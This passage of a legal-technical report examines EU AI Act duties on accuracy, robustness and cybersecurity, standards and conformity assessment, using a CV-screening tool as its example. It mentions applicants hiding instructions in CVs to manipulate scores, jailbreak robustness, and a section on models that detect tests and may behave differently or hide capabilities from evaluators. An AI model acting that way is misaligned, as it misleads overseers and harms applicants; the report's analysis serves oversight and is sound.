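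The estimate of 1.6 successes in 200 attempts comes from a success rate of 4 in 500, or 0.8%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2% to 2%, so the number could be as high as 4. This rate should not be treated like the failure rate for random typing errors, because attackers learn from each other. If one applicant publishes a trick that works, all 200 attempts might succeed. The conditions for a reassessment are therefore at least as important as the estimate.

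The recruiter's check may stop a dishonest applicant from getting an interview, but it does not help an honest applicant whom the manipulated scores have pushed off the list. The provider would need to count these cases too before calling the risk acceptable.

Test results also depend on what the testers know about the system. AESIA distinguishes attackers who see only inputs and outputs from those who know the model's design and parameters. Testers who know less will usually find fewer weaknesses, so the provider should record what they knew and explain why real attackers would not know more.

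AESIA wants the instructions for use to list the system's vulnerabilities and threats, in line with the disclosure duty in Article 13, but anyone who buys the product can read them, including an attacker. It should be enough to tell employers that CVs may contain hidden instructions and that staff must check flagged files, and to keep the CVs that got past the filter in the documentation for the authorities.

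### From the 2023 principles to the draft standard

The Joint Research Centre recommended a security risk assessment that starts from the design of the whole system, identifies the risks and leads to measures against them. It also recommended that providers repeat this process continuously and combine established security practice with controls specific to AI. These recommendations left most of the details open.

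The CEN-CENELEC draft turns the AI-specific part into a procedure:

1. Describe the system's context, how customers will run it, and the assets that need protection.
2. Identify its AI-specific vulnerabilities.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Decide which risks are relevant and which are acceptable.
5. Choose measures against each threat, with additional attention to generative AI.
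6. Test the system against poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of flaws, and let testers combine attacks as a real opponent might.
7. Document each step and prepare the information for the instructions.

The draft also specifies events in the lifecycle that trigger testing. In AESIA's public aid example, one team builds the model and another attacks every new version, using automated tests that repeat known attacks after each change. This catches old weaknesses that return with an update, but the second team has to keep adding new attacks, or the tests will soon show very little about how well the system resists attack.

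The results of the procedure feed into the provider's general risk management, and the procedure is not a separate risk management system. CEN-CENELEC's companion draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers general risk management. Even if the CV tool's security team considers a successful attack unlikely, the people responsible for the whole system still have to weigh how it would affect other applicants.

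The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in mid-2026 and gave no presumption of conformity. DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted public comments on it until 15 July, and a standards catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision that lets AI standards skip the final vote if this consultation has a positive outcome. The standards bodies would then address the comments only in the next version. If they skip the vote here, the contradictory definition of "model flaw" could end up in the first official standard.

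### Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider can also use evidence from other EU cybersecurity laws, such as a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act. Under Article 42(2), a certified system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only those the certificate covers. A certificate for the server that runs the CV tool, for example, is no evidence that the language model resists hidden instructions. The provider should compare the certificate with Article 15(5) point by point and test whatever is missing. It should also check that the certificate applies to the version on sale.

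The second route is through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Article 42(3) of the AI Act, added in 2026, treats a high-risk system as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act. According to the amendment's recitals, the product and the manufacturer's processes must fulfil the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for compliance, must also cover the requirements of Article 15.

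Article 42(3) looks more generous than Article 42(2) because it does not repeat the words "in so far as", but a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act that does not cover data poisoning should still not count as proof of protection against it. The conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act still apply, and the recitals explain that the amendment only makes the existing rule more visible and does not change how the two laws interact. Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this reading, since it says the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

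The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the X-ray vendor cannot use this route. The maker of the CV tool can use it if it sells software that customers install, but perhaps not if customers reach the tool only through a web browser, because the Act covers products and generally does not cover stand-alone online services. The route covers only cybersecurity, so the provider still has to prove accuracy and robustness separately.

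The timing is also awkward. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 42(3) applies, but Article 15 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk duties for Annex III systems begin. A provider that wants to use this route for a launch in early December 2027 would therefore have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements before they become compulsory. The standards for that Act were also unfinished in mid-2026. Even CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 40000-1-1*, which only defines the vocabulary, was still a draft, with publication planned for 6 December 2026.

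## What general-purpose AI models must and need not do

The CV-screening tool runs on another firm's language model, so much of its accuracy depends on that firm, whose duties fall under Chapter V of the Act rather than Article 15. Chapter V requires documentation for every general-purpose model and adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

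### Documentation for every model

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, lists four duties. The provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- inform companies that want to build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limitations;
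- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of its training content.

None of these duties sets a minimum level of performance. A model that often gets simple sums wrong can comply with Article 53 if its documentation is in order.

The provider of a free and open-source model needs only the copyright policy and the summary if the licence allows anyone to use, change and share the model and its parameters are public. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

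### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes such capabilities when the developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the model. A common rule of thumb estimates this number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

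Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training one with twice as many parameters on the same text would take 1.8 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

To contest the presumption, the provider must show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Nolte and colleagues point to a continuing debate about whether computing power is a good measure of risk. Computing power certainly does not measure reliability, because a model trained with 10^25 operations can still make elementary mistakes.

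The Commission can adjust the threshold through delegated acts as technology advances. As of early December 2026, neither a delegated act nor the 2026 amendment seems to have changed it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a much lower number, 10^23 operations, as a marker of whether a model is general-purpose at all. The guidelines behind this number are not binding.

The same guidelines explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Usually, it does so if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Suppose the CV company retrains a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. That takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a third of that training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 50,000 times as many.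 The CV company therefore remains the provider of a system and does not take on the duties of a model provider.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Providers of these models must notify the Commission, and Article 55 gives them four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave harmfully. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centre that stores its parameters.

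The Act places adversarial testing under model evaluation, whereas Nolte and colleagues treat it as part of cybersecurity. Because the Act ties this testing to systemic risks, testers have to check whether someone could get the model to help with a chemical weapon, but not whether a job applicant could use hidden text to raise their score, although the same weakness might allow both.

### "Adequate" and "appropriate" cybersecurity

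Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" one. If the words mean different things, the maker of a language model might be allowed to provide weaker protection than the maker of a CV-screening tool.

Nolte and colleagues set out both readings. In the dictionary, "adequate" means good enough for a purpose and "appropriate" means right for a particular situation, which could imply that "adequate" is only a minimum. A possible reason for such a difference is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider can hardly foresee every threat, whereas the provider of a CV tool knows what the tool is for.

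On the other side, Recital 115 uses both words in one sentence, in which "adequate" solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Many translations don't distinguish the words at all. Nolte and colleagues report that these versions use a single term in both articles:

| Language | Word in Articles 15(1) and 55(1)(d) |
|---|---|
| French | approprié |
| German | angemessen |
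| Italian | adeguato |
| Spanish | adecuado |

The second reading is more convincing. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and the Court of Justice looks for one meaning that fits them all. A German court would need the English text to find two standards in the word *angemessen*.

The argument from unforeseeable uses is also weak, because a stolen model can do harm in each of those uses. If protection must match the risk, a model with systemic risk will often need more protection than a recruitment tool. Nolte and colleagues leave the question open and want technical standards to settle it.

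The two articles differ in what they protect. Article 15(5) is mainly about attempts to change what a system does, while Recital 115 also covers leaks and theft of the model. Someone who copies the language model's parameters does not change any applicant's score, but can practise attacks on the copy and use the best one on the CV tool.

### No duty to withstand accidents

Chapter V contains no counterpart to Article 15(4). Nolte and colleagues find that no provision expressly requires general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, to be robust. Providers need not ensure that these models cope with noisy data or with inputs unlike their training data.

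This is true of the express duties, but Article 55 may require some robustness indirectly. Providers must mitigate systemic risks whatever their cause, and Recital 110 mentions "model reliability" as a factor in these risks. It also lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples. If many electricity companies relied on one model and it misread a new data format, the resulting blackout could be a systemic risk even without an attacker, and the model's provider would then have to mitigate that risk.

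Few failures are large enough to be a systemic risk. If the model misreads two-column CVs, for example, some applicants lose interviews, which is serious for them but far from systemic. The gap that Nolte and colleagues describe does exist for ordinary failures like this one.

They suspect that it comes from the political negotiations, since the Commission's first draft did not cover general-purpose models and the subject later attracted heavy media attention. A more principled explanation is that a model with thousands of possible uses has no single performance to keep stable. Unlike the CV company, the model's maker often can't say which errors matter for ranking applicants.

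That justifies not setting a required level, but it doesn't justify letting a model's maker measure and disclose nothing. The maker could test once whether the model's answers change with a document's layout and publish the results. Otherwise, every company that builds on the model has to discover the same weakness for itself.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the main guidance on these duties. Independent experts led its drafting, and the Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Providers that neither sign it nor follow a standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

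Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Two parts of the chapter are relevant to robustness.

Signatories must use safety mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or attempts to remove the safeguards by retraining the model. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents in English but allows them in Welsh would probably not be enough. This demanding standard applies to the measures against systemic risk, not to the model's answers in general.

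An appendix to the Code lists a lack of reliable performance, alongside hallucination and discriminatory bias, among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to consider unreliability when they look for risks. The Code does not set a required level of reliability, a test for it, or a limit on how far performance may fall when inputs change.

The Code therefore narrows the gap for large-scale accidents but leaves it open for anything smaller. It could hardly do more, because it is voluntary and is meant to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", according to a passage quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

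The Code's reporting rules cover accidents as well as attacks. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives a deadline of two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. BCLP attributes these deadlines to the Act, but Article 55 sets no number of days. Before they market a model, signatories must also send a report on systemic risks to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The CV company does not automatically receive that report.

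### Models that are right once but not every time

Recent test results show how much the missing duty can matter, even for the best models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question repeatedly.

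| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| A family solved, with credit for the best of several tries | 100% |
| A family solved consistently, across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The models could solve these problems but did not do so every time. Across the 18 models, the difference between the best-of-several score and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A company that has to read thousands of CVs may prefer a cheap, fast model, but such a model may be less consistent than the leading models.

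These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text. This is a reason to worry more about how the CV tool handles scanned documents than how it handles plain text.

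Comparing the measures is still informative, because the consistent score cannot be worked out from the single-try score. A model that is right 97% of the time may always fail the same 3% of questions, in which case it is also consistently right on 97% of them. If each attempt instead has an independent 3% chance of failure, the model gets four attempts in a row right only 0.97^4 ≈ 89% of the time. A provider can tell these cases apart only by repeating the test.

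Rankings make small error rates more harmful. If 50 people apply for a job and the tool reads each CV correctly with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, the chance that it reads all 50 correctly is

0.97^50 ≈ 22%

Nearly four out of five rankings would contain at least one misread CV, and one wrong score can push an honest applicant off the shortlist. The term "inconsistencies" within the system, used in Article 15(4), fits a tool that gives the same CV 82 points in the morning and 64 in the afternoon well. The CV company is responsible for that under the Act, even though the problem comes from a model whose maker had no duty to prevent it.

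### Models that suspect a test

Evaluations are the main evidence of compliance with the duties in Article 55, but they are reliable only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use, which has become doubtful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes several tests. In 96% of runs of one of them, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

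Even if the model considered that it might be in a test, it may not have acted differently. Anthropic's own audit came closer to checking this by examining the model's internal workings. The audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

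*EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes two ways that detecting a test can change how a model behaves. The model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. An evaluator who does not know which effect is present cannot correct the result simply by adding a safety margin.

Test awareness also leaves less usable evidence than the number of tests suggests. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful behaviour. If all of them count, the rate of such behaviour is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 960 runs, only 40 show what it does without that suspicion, and 40 clean runs support only this limit:

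1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

Even this is optimistic, because a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model expressed this suspicion too often for the results to be reliable.

Evaluations are still useful. A failure in a test proves that the model can fail, and it is easier to establish whether a model can solve a problem than how it would choose to behave. The Code also requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by hiding what it can do. A provider that relies on clean results should at least report how often the model suspected a test, and give separate results for runs where it did not. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims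 based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

The CV company has the same problem on a smaller scale. A common test for discrimination is to submit identical CVs under different names. A language model may detect such an obvious test and score the pairs equally, yet let names affect its scores in daily use. The company would get better evidence by placing a few altered CVs among genuine ones, in the format employers send, and comparing its test results with scores from live use.

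### What the CV company can demand from the model's maker

Article 53(1)(b) gives the CV company its main right to information. The model's maker must provide documentation that lets the company understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and comply with its own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture, the formats and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

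The annex does not mention test results, accuracy or robustness. A model's maker could argue that the omission is deliberate, because Article 53(1)(a) reserves the evaluation results for the authorities. The CV company could reply that the annex is only a minimum and that understanding a model's limitations well requires knowing where it fails.

The CV company has the better argument on known weaknesses. If the maker's own tests show that the model often mixes up dates in tables, leaving this out would defeat the purpose of the provision. The argument is weaker for complete test reports, since Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and weaker still for tests on CVs, which the maker has never run.

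The written agreement under Article 25(4) can give the CV company more than this, but the details are open to negotiation, in which a small software company has little power against a large AI developer. The company should therefore settle the matter before it builds its product on the model:

| What the CV company needs | Can it get this from the model's maker? |
|---|---|
| Input formats and size limits | Yes, under Annex XII |
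| Type and origin of the training data | Yes, under Annex XII |
| Known weaknesses, such as errors with tables | Probably, as "limitations" under Article 53(1)(b) |
| Notice before the model changes, and continued access to the old version | Only if the written agreement provides for it |
| Access for deeper tests of the model | Only if the written agreement provides for it |
| Error rates on real CVs | No, the company has to measure them itself |

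Under the Code's transparency chapter, signatories normally have to answer a justified request for further information from such a company within 14 days. The company should read the acceptable use policy first. If the policy forbids recruitment decisions, the maker can say that it never supplied the model for this purpose, and the company will struggle to claim any help.

Whatever it receives, the CV company still has to prove that the whole tool meets Article 15. A high benchmark score for the language model is not enough, and a supplier's refusal to cooperate does not remove the duty. If the company can't gather enough evidence by testing the finished product, it has to choose another model or give the language model a smaller role, such as extracting dates and job titles while fixed rules calculate the score.

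To check consistency, the company could take 300 real CVs, prepare four versions of each with the same content in different layouts, and score every version four times, for a total of 4,800 scores. It should count how many applicants would move on or off the shortlist depending on the version or the run, since this is the harm that matters to them. It also has to repeat the test when the model changes, so it needs a contract that stops the maker from replacing the model without notice.

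An open model may make this easier, although its maker has to provide less documentation. Article 53(2) exempts the maker of an open-source model without systemic risk from informing the companies that use it. Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement, but one is unlikely when a developer lets anyone download its model and may not know that the CV company exists. However, the company holds the model's parameters, so it can run as many tests as its budget allows, inspect the model when a test fails, and keep the version it tested for as long as it likes.

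## Proving conformity while the standards are unfinished

From December 2027, the CV company may not sell its tool until a conformity assessment has shown that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the type of system, the provider does this check alone or with a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Harmonised standards are meant to make the check easier, but the one on robustness does not exist yet.

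### Who does the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the routes, though it still shows paragraph 3 as it stood before the 2026 amendment. Under the amended text, three typical systems take these routes:

| System | Procedure | Does an outside body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool (Annex III, point 4) | Internal control under Annex VI | No |
| Software that identifies people in camera footage (Annex III, point 1) | Annex VII, unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Yes, for now |
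| X-ray classifier (Annex I, Section A) | The procedure for medical devices, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements | Yes |

The CV company assesses its own product. Annex VI requires it to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, to examine the technical documentation against the high-risk requirements, and to check that the development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before launch. The procedure doesn't require new tests either, so weak evidence in the documentation will weaken the assessment.

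This self-assessment route is open whether or not standards exist. The Commission can close it for particular uses through a delegated act, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III, because their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt itself. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. If the system will be used by law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or by EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

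According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under point 4.4, the body can also require further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. A vague robustness report is therefore more likely to cause problems for the provider under this procedure than under self-assessment.

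The text is less clear about a partial set of standards. Suppose by December 2027 harmonised standards exist for logging, transparency and human oversight, but not for robustness, and a provider of face identification software applies all three. The provider probably still needs a notified body, because it has to demonstrate compliance with every high-risk requirement and no standard covers robustness. The notified body would also have to examine the whole system, because Article 43(1) limits the body's work to part of a standard only where the Official Journal has published that standard with a restriction.

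### Products with their own assessment

In 2026, the European Union kept the existing procedures for products in Section A of Annex I and added the AI requirements to them. The body that assesses the X-ray classifier as a medical device must also assess its robustness and the vendor's quality management system. If a product also falls under Annex III, as medical software that sorts emergency patients by urgency does, the provider follows only the product procedure.

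Where product law allows self-assessment, a manufacturer may still use it for a product with high-risk AI, but only after applying harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These do not exist yet, so a toy maker with a high-risk AI component could not use self-assessment today.

The timing for notified bodies is also a problem. Bodies that already assess Section A products may assess high-risk AI too, if earlier checks covered certain rules on their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital describes their interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the X-ray vendor's duties begin. The article itself sets only an application deadline and does not end the power, and it should prevail over the recital. The vendor should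 still ask its notified body now whether it has applied, and for which types of AI, since a designation covers only the types it lists.

### What the technical file must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum content of the technical documentation. It has no separate chapter on robustness, so the evidence is spread over many points:

| Point | Required content | Example for the CV tool |
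|---|---|---|
| 1(a), 1(c) | Versions of the system and its software | The version of the language model that the company tested |
| 2(a) | Development steps, including the use of other firms' pre-trained systems | How the company adapted the language model |
| 2(b) | Design choices and trade-offs | Why it chose a slower PDF reader that copes with two columns |
| 2(c) | How the components feed into each other | The path from the PDF to the ranking, including any backup |
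| 2(f) | Planned changes and how the system will stay compliant | The test that a new language model must pass |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, data and metrics, with signed and dated reports | Scores for the same CVs in different layouts |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | The filter for hidden instructions |
| 3 | Limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes, input specifications | File formats and languages that the tool reads badly |
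| 5, 6, 9 | Risk management, changes made, monitoring after release | The risk file, the change log and the monitoring plan |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's own solutions | See below |

Point 3 requires figures for accuracy, but nothing in the annex requires a figure or a pass mark for robustness. Article 11(1) still requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system complies. A provider that named a robustness metric and attached a report with poor results could fill every heading without meeting that requirement. The file therefore has to state what result the provider considered good enough, and why.

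Point 7 takes the most work while standards are missing. A provider that has applied no harmonised standard must describe in detail how it meets the requirements and list any other standards or specifications it used. Read literally, the text allows a provider that has applied a single harmonised standard, on any subject, to leave out this description. That can't be the intention, since the authorities wouldn't learn how the provider meets the requirements the standard doesn't cover. The provider should describe how it meets each requirement that has no standard.

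Smaller companies that choose the simplified documentation must use a form that the Commission has to provide, and notified bodies must accept that form. The companies still need the same test results.

### One finished standard and many drafts

In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's research service. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

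EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to be published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

| Subject | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
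| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Bias; data quality | prEN 18283; prEN 18284 | Drafts |

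prEN 18229-2 used to be the number of a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, and AESIA's accuracy guide still cites it under that title. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed part 2 as "Transparency". The German standards body DIN now lists accuracy as part 4 and robustness as part 5. A provider that follows older guidance and orders part 2 will get a document on transparency.

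The quality management draft went out for public consultation in late 2025, and the Official Journal cited the finished standard about a year later. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to reach consultation by about the end of 2026 to help providers of Annex III systems before December 2027. Work on that draft began only in August, so providers should plan to launch without the finished standard.

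### What EN 18286 can and cannot prove

The consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), covers how a company assigns responsibility, verifies its systems, deals with suppliers, handles changes and reports incidents. It defines quality as compliance with the AI Act and other applicable rules, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. A company that already has a quality system, as makers of medical devices usually do, can add the new requirements to it instead of running a second one.

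CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which describes the contribution of the consumer organisation ANEC, says the standard will provide stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard can do this only indirectly, by requiring the X-ray vendor to plan its tests, sign the reports and follow up on failures. A vendor that does all this can still sell a classifier that misses too many cases of pneumonia.

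It is also uncertain whether following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17 on quality management. But when the EU legislators called in 2026 for standards that serve both the AI Act and product law, they also mentioned a presumption for Section 3 of Chapter III, which includes Article 17. The Commission would also have had little reason to cite the standard if citing it had no effect. A provider can reasonably rely on the standard for Article 17, but not for Article 15.

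Other documents create no presumption of conformity. The standards bodies have adopted the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 at European level, but the Official Journal has not cited it under the AI Act, so Tamponi and colleagues are wrong to call it an existing harmonised standard. The Official Journal has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, either. A certificate for it may be useful evidence of good organisation, but it has no special legal effect under the Act.

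### Can one standard fit every system?

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that providers can learn how to test robustness from general ("horizontal") standards. They expect such standards to leave so much open that providers make arbitrary choices, and they point out that the Commission's request allows for sector-specific specifications. In their layered proposal, general standards would define shared principles and terms, and the field standards mentioned earlier would also show where in the lifecycle each risk arises. Their repository would hold test methods, benchmarks and lessons from regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), and would be easier to update than a standard.

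*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) also proposes layers, but its general standards would cover more. They would define families of tests, such as those for unfamiliar data or calibration, and the form the evidence must take. Sector profiles would add the pass marks. A profile for clinical software could set a minimum sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of healthy patients the software correctly identifies as healthy) for a stated range of disease rates.

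A calculation shows why the disease rate matters. Suppose the X-ray classifier finds 92% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of patients without pneumonia. In an emergency ward where 20% of patients have pneumonia, the share of correct alerts is

(0.20 × 0.92) / (0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

At routine check-ups where 2% of people have the condition, the share of alerts that are correct falls to about 27%. If a general standard required 80% of alerts to be correct, the classifier would pass for use on the ward but fail for check-ups, even though it reads the images equally well in both places. The classifier might still be acceptable for check-ups if a radiologist reviews every alert.

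The strongest argument for general standards is that they make evidence comparable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without them, every provider would have to devise its own way to prove conformity, and assessors would face a different kind of evidence each time. Shared tests also let laboratories use the same tools for hospital software and railway systems, even if the pass marks differ.

The same AI model can give different answers to the same input, so Bisconti and Galisai want laboratories to reproduce the measured property within stated limits rather than each individual output. Suppose one laboratory runs 600 robustness tests and finds 12 failures (2.0%), and another repeats them and finds 17 (2.8%). The difference is smaller than one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

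Both proposals are more convincing for medicine than for recruitment. A clinical profile can build on existing practice in assessing health technology, but there is no established limit on how often software may misrank job applicants. The people who write a recruitment profile would have to make that value judgement themselves. Writing it would also take time, since CEN and CENELEC have needed more than three years to complete one harmonised standard. It would be sensible to finish the general methods first, then add pass marks in fields that already have a basis for them. Until then, providers have to set and defend their own pass marks.

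The 2026 amendment moves slightly in this direction. An addition to Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together. According to the recitals, these should build on the harmonised standards for both, so they will have to wait until the AI Act's own standards are finished. The duty covers products under Annex I, so it does not help the CV company.

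### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the standards. It wants the standards bodies' minutes and the experts' affiliations made public. It relies on the 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

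In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it regards the drafting as a private activity based on consensus, and says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content if a standard is legally sound. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object.

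This only partly answers the complaint. Checking a finished standard against the Act can reveal a missing requirement, but the Act sets no number for acceptable robustness, so a standard with a lenient test could still pass. The Commission also told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It receives reports every six months on how small companies and civil society took part, but without the affiliations it can hardly judge whether large companies dominate. CEN-CENELEC, however, says the committee has the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation. ANEC's experts also worked on EN 18286 from the start.

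Finished standards can also be hard to access because they are under copyright. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because they can't read the official one. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards in the *Public.Resource.Org* case in 2024, but that case concerned requests for documents, and a company that needs the text quickly will usually still have to buy it. Consultation drafts are sometimes free, as the quality management draft was, but a provider must not certify its product against one because the final wording may differ.

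### If the standards never arrive

According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, deliver work that does not match the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. A system that follows these specifications gains a presumption of conformity, as with a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Providers that depart from harmonised standards have no such duty, so common specifications would be harder to depart from.

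The standards bodies have clearly missed their deadline, but Article 41 allows common specifications only if, in addition, no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable period. The Commission could argue that one is expected because two projects began in August 2026. Under the recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, common specifications are an "exceptional fall back solution", and the Commission should consider whether the delay is due to technical complexity, as it plausibly is here.

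No common specifications seem to exist for Article 15 as of early December 2026. If the accuracy and robustness standards fall far behind schedule in 2027, the case for common specifications will be strong, particularly for biometric systems, whose providers cannot assess their own systems without either harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications would also be free to read, because the Commission would have to publish them as law. But the Commission would face the same difficulty as the standards bodies in deciding how much robustness to require.

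### A checklist for building the file now

1. Record the system's class, the assessment route and the reasons for both. If the route needs a notified body, ask for its designation, its waiting time and the evidence it expects.
2. Base the quality management system on the published EN 18286:2026, not on the 2025 draft.
3. Divide Article 15 into separate requirements and give each one a row in a table, with the provider's claim, the pass mark, the test report and the version tested. Bisconti and Galisai recommend such a cross-reference table because assessors can then find the evidence without the provider's help.
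4. For each requirement without a harmonised standard, write the description that point 7 of Annex IV demands. Name the other documents used, with their edition and date, and explain what they leave out.
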